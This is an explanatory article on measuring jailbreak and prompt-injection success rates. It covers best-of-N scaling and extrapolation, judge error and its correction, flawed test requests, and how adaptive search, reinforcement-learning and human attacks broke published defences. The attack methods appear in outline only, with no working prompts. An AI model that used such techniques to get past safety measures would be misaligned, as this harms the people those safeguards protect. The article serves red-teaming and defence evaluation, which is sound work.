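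A small number of very hard requests cause this. Once attackers have succeeded on the easier requests, almost all the others have a tiny chance of success per attempt, so the average success rate rises more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law only if the success probabilities have a particular distribution near zero. Against Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose faster than a power law. Attackers succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the curve.

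### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running 1,000 attempts at every goal is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. One shortcut is to apply the formula to each goal separately, using the success rate observed for that goal, and then average the results. This avoids the mistake described in the previous section, but it treats any goal with no observed successes as impossible. A goal with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, yet 1,000 attempts would achieve it 86% of the time.

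*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER that allows for such goals. It assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). When α is small, a large share of the goals have success probabilities very close to zero. SABER fits α and β to the number of successes on each goal, taking into account that small counts are partly luck.

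Averaging the simple formula over a beta distribution gives, for large N,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The part in square brackets is a constant, so α alone sets the speed. Multiplying the attempts by ten multiplies the share of unbroken goals by 10^(−α). A larger α therefore means a faster rise. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but the formula is clear.)

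The version that worked best in most of their tests starts from a measured rate at n attempts and extrapolates:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, suppose attackers achieve 60% of the goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.37. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unachieved 40% by 0.43, which leaves 17%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 83%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They ran 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals to establish the true rates, then used SABER to predict ASR@1000 from a random 100 attempts per goal. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% and the shortcut 67.0%, while the true rate was 88.6%. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Using 200 attempts per goal, it estimated that achieving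 95% of goals would take 466 attempts in one case and 382 in another. The true numbers were 484 and 320.

The same experiments show why a ranking of attacks can depend on N. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. One used a model trained to write jailbreaks, and the other made random changes to the text. The fitted curves imply success rates of about 27% and 15% on a single attempt, so the trained attacker looks much stronger. But its α was only 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the random changes. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they achieved 92.6% of the goals, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker. The trained attacker was very good at some goals but almost useless on others, where more attempts add few successes.

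SABER's beta distribution did not fit the data acceptably in three of the 12 combinations, though its predictions stayed fairly accurate there. A more basic problem is that a beta distribution allows for no impossible goals, so the formula implies that an attacker will achieve every goal given enough attempts. That may be false for a defence that blocks some requests completely.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a group of impossible goals and fitting the rest by a simpler method. Their version did not match the data it was fitted to. On one model it gave a success rate of 55% at 100 attempts, where they had measured 67%. The attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some goals but rarely for many others, and one beta curve could not describe both groups. They declined to predict anything beyond 100 attempts. Since they changed the method, this isn't a direct test of SABER,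 but their check of comparing the fitted curve with the measured rates is worth copying before extrapolating. The check has to use the beta curve itself, because the extrapolation formula that starts from a measured rate matches that rate automatically.

Testers can also improve predictions by dividing their attempts unevenly among goals. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses a beta distribution, reports more accurate forecasts when a disproportionate share of a fixed budget goes to the harder problems. This makes sense because the hard goals determine what happens at large N.

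### Choosing N from the threat model

N should be the number of attempts a real attacker could make under the threat model. Testers should set it before they see any results, because otherwise they can too easily pick the N that makes a defence look best.

An attempt can mean several things. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* for counting calls to the target model. Every jailbreak that works through ordinary access requires such calls, and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders can only guess how much computation a closed model uses. Developers also limit calls. Commercial services restrict how fast a customer can send requests, and repeated attacks may trigger abuse detection and get the account suspended.

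The number of calls to the target doesn't measure all the computation an attack uses. Some attacks use a second model to write and revise prompts before sending anything, which reduces calls to the target but adds computation elsewhere. He et al. therefore record calls to the attacker's own model separately. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that one step of prompt optimisation can take up to about 100 times as much computation as sampling another response. An attacker limited by computing power may do best with many tries of a mediocre prompt, while one who fears a ban may prefer a few tries of a good one.

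Bans can make a modest defence useful again. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of succeeding before the account closes is p / [p + 0.05 × (1 − p)]. For the defence at the start of this section, which halves p from 1% to 0.5%, that chance falls from 17% to 9%, even if the attacker never stops trying. If the attacker can open ten accounts, the chance falls from 84% to 62%. A test that allows 1,000 attempts without bans would miss this benefit, but it would be the right test for a model that attackers can download and run on their own computers, where nobody can ban them.

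The number of attempts varies in the same way for prompt injection. CAISI advises testing repeated attempts where an attacker can make them without significant downside. An attacker may get dozens of tries with almost no effort by sending an agent a stream of emails, or only one if the first failed attempt alerts the user.

Developers may also care about all users combined rather than one attacker. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur when millions of people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour and extrapolates to the scale of deployment, since testing billions of queries in advance is impractical. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling those users will send.

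Because attackers differ so much, a curve of ASR@N against N is more useful than any single point on it. Readers can look up the number of attempts that fits their own situation and see whether the ranking changes nearby. When He and colleagues compared 11 attacks this way on Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a second model to search for prompts had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. After 100 calls, best-of-N was ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%. A paper that reported only one of these points could have ranked either attack first, depending on which point it chose. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* found that rankings of models by safety also changed once attackers could sample repeatedly.

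A curve also shows when more attempts stop helping. If an attack sends eight fixed prompts to a model with its randomness switched off, calls after the eighth only repeat earlier results, so the curve is flat from there on.

Some reversals in ranking have causes besides the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, one that rewrites requests and one that uses a fictional scenario. Under one set of rules, the rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. Under a second set, which allowed each attack at most five candidate responses per goal, the rewriting attack trailed by 16% to 66%. But it had also gone from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. To isolate the effect of the number of attempts, a tester has to keep the rest of the attack unchanged.

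For an attack that makes independent attempts, the curve costs nothing extra once the tester has saved the result of every attempt. If k of M attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, for instance, an attacker with 10 attempts would have had a 19% chance. Averaging this over all the goals gives ASR@N for every N up to M. The method doesn't work for attacks that learn from one attempt to the next, because shuffling their attempts would mix early, clumsy ones with later, better ones. For those, the tester has to record the call on which each goal first fell.

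## Checking the harmful requests and the judge

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every request in the test is harmful and that the judge is right about every response. Often neither is true, and either mistake can make a safety gain look much larger or smaller than it is.

### Requests that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that major AI companies restrict. The baseline success rate, with no jailbreak, ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B and reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Either these models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

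Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult-content category included a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works and a request for tips on using adult dating apps. On any reasonable reading, the companies' policies don't forbid answering either one.

They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. One request asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Complying with it would clearly break the policy, and Llama 3 refused. Two requests were clearly acceptable and seven were borderline. Many began with "Can you", so a model could say yes and ask for details without producing anything forbidden. One asked for campaign materials suited to different demographic groups but didn't say that the campaign was political,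 and Llama 3 took it to be about marketing. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. With requests like these, that figure is little evidence of whether the models break the ban.

If a test includes harmless requests, a developer can improve the score without making the model safer. Suppose 30 of the 100 requests in a test are harmless, and a model answers all 30 of them along with 10 of the 70 harmful ones. The plain-request baseline is 40%. Training the model to refuse the harmless requests would lower the baseline by 30 points, to 10%, but it would prevent no harm and make the model less useful. A defence that stopped all ten real failures would lower the baseline by only 10 points, to 30%.

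A request can also stop being a fair test when policies change. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that unaltered requests from JailbreakBench, a widely used public set, often succeed on older models and sometimes on newer ones, possibly because updated policies no longer prohibit some of these requests. Developers also disagree about what counts as harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that AdvBench, another popular set, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend keeping only requests that most or all developers would consider harmful, so that a test doesn't penalise a developer for behaviour it chose to allow.

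Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation FAR.AI, checked the requests in *AI Security Leaderboard* more carefully than most. They had a language model draft technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and selected 180. Two outside experts then rated each one on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond any ordinary legitimate use, and whether someone could reword it innocently without changing what it asked for. The team revised the requests that fell short. A question about how to get a gun to shoot a crowd fails the last test, because removing the stated purpose leaves an ordinary question about getting a gun.

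The experts partly disagreed about whether the requests in chemistry and explosives were harmful, because harmful and legitimate knowledge overlap there. FAR.AI therefore also sent the models the requests without any jailbreak and asked them whether the requests were harmful. In those two fields, every model refused almost all the requests and classed them as harmful.

A high plain-request baseline is a good reason to reread the requests, but testers shouldn't delete every request that a model answers. That would remove real failures along with the harmless requests and force the baseline to zero. It is better to judge each request against a written policy before seeing any responses.

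### How judge errors distort a gain

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a successful attack, or it can count a failed attack as a success. Two rates describe how often it gets each kind of case right or wrong:

- the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes;
- the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes.

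The measured attack success rate combines the two:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and a defence really does stop 90% of successful attacks.

| True rate without and with the defence | Measured rate | True reduction | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 4% | 39% → 8.4% | 90% | 78% |
| 2% → 0.2% | 6.7% → 5.2% | 90% | 23% |

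The same defence, scored by the same judge, looks reasonably effective when the baseline attack success rate is high and weak when it is low. False positives cause most of this difference. The judge counts about 5% of failed attacks as successes whether the defence is on or off, and at a low baseline nearly all attacks fail. Even a perfect defence would have a measured attack success rate of about 5%.

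Judge error distorts differences in percentage points less. It multiplies the true difference by TPR − FPR, which is 0.85 here, so a fall of 36 points is measured as 30.6 and a fall of 1.8 points as 1.5. This factor is the same at every baseline, provided the defence doesn't change the judge's error rates.

Judge errors can also make a rate look too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is one third for the judge in the table. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

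### How accurate judges are

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common judges against human labels on two sets of responses. JADES agreed with the labels most often, 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. The inventors of JADES built the first set, which might have favoured their judge, but JADES also did best on the second set, which the inventors of a rival judge built.

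Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. People had labelled 73 of the 330 responses in the second set as successful attacks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision, the share of its reported successes that were real, was 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 of the 73 real successes. Its total was fairly close to 73 only because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out.

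Some judges err mainly by missing real successes. FAR.AI's judge combined three automatic scores and counted a success only if all three were high enough. Timm and colleagues compared it with hand labels on 600 responses and found a false positive rate of 2.3%, but the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology it missed 33%. If it missed a third of successes for every jailbreak, even a jailbreak that always worked in biology would score about 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI did find universal jailbreaks for biology on one older model, so the judge must miss fewer successes for some jailbreaks than for others.

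Errors also build up when attackers get many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% per response would wrongly credit attackers with 39.5% of goals after 50 failed attempts at each, if its mistakes were independent. A judge that looks very accurate on single responses may therefore be useless for a test that counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds.

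### Correcting the measured rate

If the error rates are known, testers can turn the formula round:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for AI judges. In the example above, it corrects a measured rate of 8.4% to (0.084 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 4%, the true rate. The formula requires the TPR to be above the FPR, since otherwise the judge is no better than guessing.

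Testers have to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labelled by hand, and at low success rates the corrected rate depends heavily on the FPR. Suppose the measured rate is 5.2%. The corrected rate is 1.4% if the FPR is 4% and 0.2% if it is 5%. If the FPR is 6%, the corrected rate is negative, and testers would have to report zero. A sample of 200 hand-labelled failures is too small to distinguish these cases. If the judge marks 10 of them as successes, the estimated FPR is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. When the judge makes more false positives than there are real successes, the correction is unreliable unless testers label a very large sample.

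A poor judge makes this worse, because the uncertainty in the corrected rate grows in proportion to 1 / (TPR − FPR). It is about 1.2 times as large for the judge in the table and five times as large for one whose two rates differ by 0.2. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 that reports a success rate of 30%. A confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points would require about 200 labelled responses, even with unlimited test responses. The corrected rate here is zero, because false positives alone would produce the 30%.

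The judge's error rates also have to be measured on responses like those in the test. Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged the same share of safe responses in the benchmark, it would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, but the measured rate under jailbreaks was 18.65%. Correcting that rate with the reported error rates would give minus 42%. The responses used to check the judge must therefore have been harder to classify than those in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, but argue that grading models against a fixed reference removes part of the error. This can remove only the part that affects the model and the reference alike.

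Using a judge's error rates on one system to correct its scores for another is especially risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with judges that marked exam answers right or wrong. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates could favour the worse model with high confidence. In simulations where the judge was weak and its accuracy differed greatly between models, the shared correction did more harm than no correction.

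Another method relies less on the formula. Testers label a random sample of the actual test responses, take the success rate that people found in it, and adjust for the difference between the judge's rate on the whole test and its rate on the sample. If people find 12% in the sample, and the judge finds 16% in the sample and 15% overall, the simplest version of the estimate is 12 + (15 − 16) = 11%. Fiedler found a refined version of this method steadier when judges were weak. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works when the share of successes in the labelled responses differs from the share in the test, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. It is hard to trust that they do when comparing a system with and without a defence, so labelling fresh responses from each version is safer.

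### When a change of style looks like a change in safety

A judge's verdict depends on how a response is written as well as on what it contains. A defence or an attack may change the model's style, which can change the judge's error rates and so create an apparent gain or hide a real one.

Suppose attackers truly succeed 10% of the time both with and without a defence, and the judge's TPR is 0.9. Without the defence, the model often refuses in a rambling way that confuses the judge, so the FPR is 10%. With the defence, it refuses bluntly and the FPR drops to 1%. The measured success rate falls from 18% to 9.9%, an apparent cut of 45%, although the defence changed only how the model words its refusals.

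A defence that does halve the true rate, from 20% to 10%, can still look worthless. If it works by making the model produce garbled text, and this raises the FPR from 2% to 12%, the measured rate goes from 19.6% to 19.8%. Something like this may happen with "circuit breakers", which train a model to produce incoherent output when a request leads it towards unsafe content. Beyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that judges have a higher FPR on models defended this way.

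A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of responses from each. It reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because on the second system it misses fewer successful attacks and counts more failed attacks as successes.

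Judges have disagreed about which model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.27 million responses and found that their success rates differed by up to 25% depending on the attack and up to 24% depending on the model.

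Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a single attack's measured success rate. They scored their eight jailbreaks with three judges. The simplest was keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's instructions. It scored refusals as zero and gave other answers separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they were. A total of at least 7 out of 10 counted as a success.

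One attack translated the requests into less widely spoken languages and translated the answers back. Across 150 cases, 50 on each of three models, its success rate was 96.0% when judged by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the language model.

The researchers found the reason when they read 50 of Vicuna's responses. In 31 of them, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Such a response contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a success. At most 19 of the 50 could have been real successes, but the classifier had counted 40, so at least 21 of those were wrong.

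The language model was not always stricter than the classifier. For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. Disagreement doesn't prove which judge is wrong, and nobody had checked the language model against independent human labels in this setting. The language model had also helped to build or guide some of the attacks. The large gap for the translation attack is well explained, but the other differences could come from judge errors or from different definitions of success.

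### An audit against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a more direct test based on 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack, including plain requests, on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People rated responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four automatic judges.

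The judges did little better than chance. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the score above which a response counts as a success didn't help much. The chance that a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. Taking a vote among judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

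These results seem to contradict Mu's, in which HarmBench's judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time on one set. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. To save effort, the *Coin Flip* audit labelled only responses that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the obvious refusals but kept the harmless responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Suppose 900 of a test's 1,000 responses are obvious refusals and 100 are doubtful. A judge that gets all the refusals right and guesses on the rest will be right about 95% of the time overall, but only about 50% of the time in an audit of the doubtful ones.

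The audit shows that judges can be very unreliable on doubtful responses, though it doesn't show that they guess at random on ordinary test responses. This unreliability matters a great deal when true successes are rare, because most of the responses counted as successes are then doubtful ones.

The audit also suggests that much of the reported success of some attacks comes from judge errors. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the best-of-N attack, which can make up to 10,000 tries per request, from the highest rate to the lowest. The corrected rates are rough because the adjustment removes false positives but doesn't add back successes the judge missed. The audit couldn't count those because it labelled only flagged responses. Still, the drop for best-of-N is consistent with false positives building up over many tries.

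The raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so a confident but useless answer counted as harmful. A judge designed to detect useful help would disagree with the raters about such answers and still be correct by its own standard. The paper is also careless with some of its totals. For example, it reports 1,437 harmful responses, or 78% of the 6,642, but 1,437 is 22% of that total.

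### A checking procedure

Testers should write down what counts as a success before they look at any responses. "The model didn't refuse" is a poor criterion, as the translation attack shows. For dangerous instructions, FAR.AI required a response to be relevant to the attacker's goal and to give specific, actionable guidance. Harassment doesn't need this test of usefulness, because the text itself may be the harm. The criterion should also cover awkward cases, such as an answer that is detailed but wrong.

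People should then label a sample of responses by hand for every combination of system and attack under comparison, including the same system with the defence on and off. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* chose its judge by checking agreement with human labels both with and without defences. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. This is enough to catch a judge that fails badly, but it gives a very rough estimate of the TPR if only ten of the 100 are real successes. Labellers shouldn't know which system produced a response or what the judge decided. Two people should label some of the same responses to show how far they agree, as Timm and colleagues did for a fifth of their sample.

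Because successes are often rare, it can make sense to label equal numbers of responses that the judge did and didn't flag as successes, then scale the results up to the full test. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and people label 50 flagged responses and 50 unflagged ones. Of these, 45 of the flagged responses and 1 of the unflagged are real successes. Counting directly from the sample gives a TPR of 98% (45/46) and an FPR of 9% (5/54). But each flagged response in the sample represents two in the test, and each unflagged one represents 18. The full test therefore contains about 90 + 18 = 108 real successes, the TPR is about 83% and the FPR about 1%. The estimated success rate is 10.8%, with no need for the correction formula. A single labeled response accounts for 18 of those successes, so it would be wise to label more of the unflagged ones.

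Testers should report the TPR and FPR separately for each system and attack, along with the number of labels each rate is based on. Readers can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether a judge inflates or lowers the success rate, and an average over all systems would hide the differences that create false gains.

Finally, people should re-check the attacks that the judge called successes, ideally all of them when there are few. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) audited two judges for attacks on AI agents and found that they agreed with manual inspection 94% and 98% of the time. Every disagreement was a failed attack that the judge had called a success, so re-checking the successes would have caught them all.

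This step is most valuable at low success rates. In the example where a true fall from 2% to 0.2% was measured as 6.7% to 5.2%, a test with 1,000 responses on each side would leave about 119 flagged responses to read. Removing the false positives would give rates of 1.8% and 0.18%, slightly too low because the judge still misses a tenth of the successes. The relative reduction would still be correct, at 90%, because the judge misses the same share on both sides. If the defence changes that share, the relative reduction will be wrong, and the only way to detect this is to label some of the apparent failures.

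## Finding out whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak

Even with sound requests and an accurate judge, a low attack success rate can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacks are weak. Suppose attackers with a fixed list of attacks achieve 1 of 100 harmful goals against a defended system. Without the defence, the same attacks might have achieved 90 of the goals, or only 1. Running them on the undefended system as a baseline shows which is true, but not whether attackers who adapted their attacks to the defence could still have achieved the 90 goals.

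A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks written before anyone tested the defence. An attacker develops an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test, using feedback from it. The two often give very different attack success rates for the same system.

### Old attacks on a new system

Static attacks tend to work best on the systems on which people first found them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how well they transfer to other models. Language models attacked other language models in 21 simulated tasks, such as scoring a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets. The researchers then replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks. These inputs worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally succeeded on and 12% of the time against the two other models in the study. A list of attacks collected from other models can therefore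 give a low success rate on a new model that attackers could break just as easily.

The difference can be large, as in CAISI's exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, where new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The exercise used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that places an AI agent in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. The red-teamers attacked the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version. They developed the new attacks on some of the office tasks and measured the 81% success rate on others. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so their success did not depend on quirks of a few office tasks.

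The upgrade may still have helped, since the older version might have been even easier to break with the same effort. A fair comparison would require red-teamers to attack both versions equally hard.

### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some of the defences add reminders to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some put a separate detector in front of the model, and some run a hidden check that an injected instruction should disturb.

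The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a prompt would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts. In search-based attacks, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising earlier attempts. Human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

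Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and search raised this to 96%. Against two prompt-based defences, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Circuit breakers, a training method that makes a model's unsafe output incoherent, failed every time.

Nasr and colleagues also ran static attacks and search on models with no added defence, which makes their results much easier to interpret. These are some of the success rates for two of the models:

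| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (a hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time, with or without a defence. Anyone who tested a new defence on this model with that attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate, whether or not the defence worked. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

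On Gemini, PIGuard lowered the static attack success rate from 30% to 0%, a relative reduction of 100%. Under search, it lowered the rate from 100% to 71%, a relative reduction of 29%. PIGuard therefore makes this model harder to attack, but by far less than the static test suggests. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit this, because Spotlighting cut the success rate of the search attack from 75% to 47%. Each rate is based on about 80 test cases, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in which cases were chosen. But search results vary a lot from run to run, and the researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

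### Static disguises and tailored prompts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Outsiders can't switch off a commercial model's safety training to get an undefended baseline, but they can compare weak and strong attacks on it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) did this in June 2026 for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the response was harmful.

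The static attacks put each request through six fixed disguises, such as encoding the text or adding a role-play framing. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. In an adaptive tree search, an attacking model writes several prompts, keeps the promising ones and revises them. This search succeeded on 8.52% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5. Testers who used only the static attacks would have thought both models almost immune.

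The static rates are shares of attempts, which exaggerates the contrast a little. But even if the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, the disguises together would have succeeded on only 1% of the requests, still far below 8.5%.

Learning from refusals may not explain most of the gap. About half of the search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, and a search normally sends its first prompts before it gets any replies. Those successes probably came from having a capable model write a new prompt for each request. A static set has no such prompts, but a tester could produce them without feedback from the target.

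Fable 5 had a lower overall attack success rate than Opus 4.8, but it often returned nothing. Among prompts that got a reply, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty reply still stops an attacker, so the lower overall rate is real, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 is harder to break once it answers.

### The same mistake with image classifiers

Before chatbots became common, researchers had learned from work on adversarial examples to distrust static tests. Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Attackers usually make one by computing the classifier's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect its error, and then changing the pixels to increase that error.

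Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied, sometimes unintentionally, on making the gradient useless. Standard attacks follow the gradient to find images that fool the classifier, so they failed even though many such images still existed. Athalye and colleagues used attacks that worked around this problem, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They could not refute the claims made for adversarial training, which keeps generating new attacks while the classifier learns. One classifier trained this way still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack.

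After this, papers proposing new defences began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports breaking all 13 of the defences it examined, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13. A claim that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" is therefore weak evidence unless readers can see what the attackers tried.

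Adversarial training has continued to hold up, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Some other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only changes even smaller than imperceptible ones.

An algorithm that needed little compute could attack image classifiers better than any person. Nasr and colleagues point out that no automatic attack on language models is yet as reliable. When an automatic attack on a language model fails, testers should therefore be slower to credit the defence than image researchers were.

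### Checking that an attack is strong enough

Testers should first run the attack with the defence switched off. If the attack fails there too, they can't credit the defence with stopping it. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, reports a similar problem with an adaptive test. The researchers used a program that improves its injections based on their scores, but in most set-ups every injection scored zero, so the program had nothing to learn from. They state that such a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and they claim only that their method resists static attacks.

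The undefended rate can also show that a verdict on a defence is too harsh. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an adaptive jailbreak succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended agent, 39.9% against one defence and 35.2% against another. The paper concludes that adaptation defeats both defences. Both performed poorly, but the first still prevented a fifth of the successes and the second nearly a third.

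The next step is to tell the attackers how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes this rule from cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its keys. A defence may keep a secret, but the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A new random number for each query can qualify, but an unpublished prompt that stays the same for every user is much harder to justify.

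Attacks can succeed much more often when they draw on knowledge of the defence. On one model, a search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues supplied them. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including MELON, and wrote attacks tailored to them, raising success rates by up to 50–60%. Because an assistant can now read the defence's code, testers have little excuse for skipping this step.

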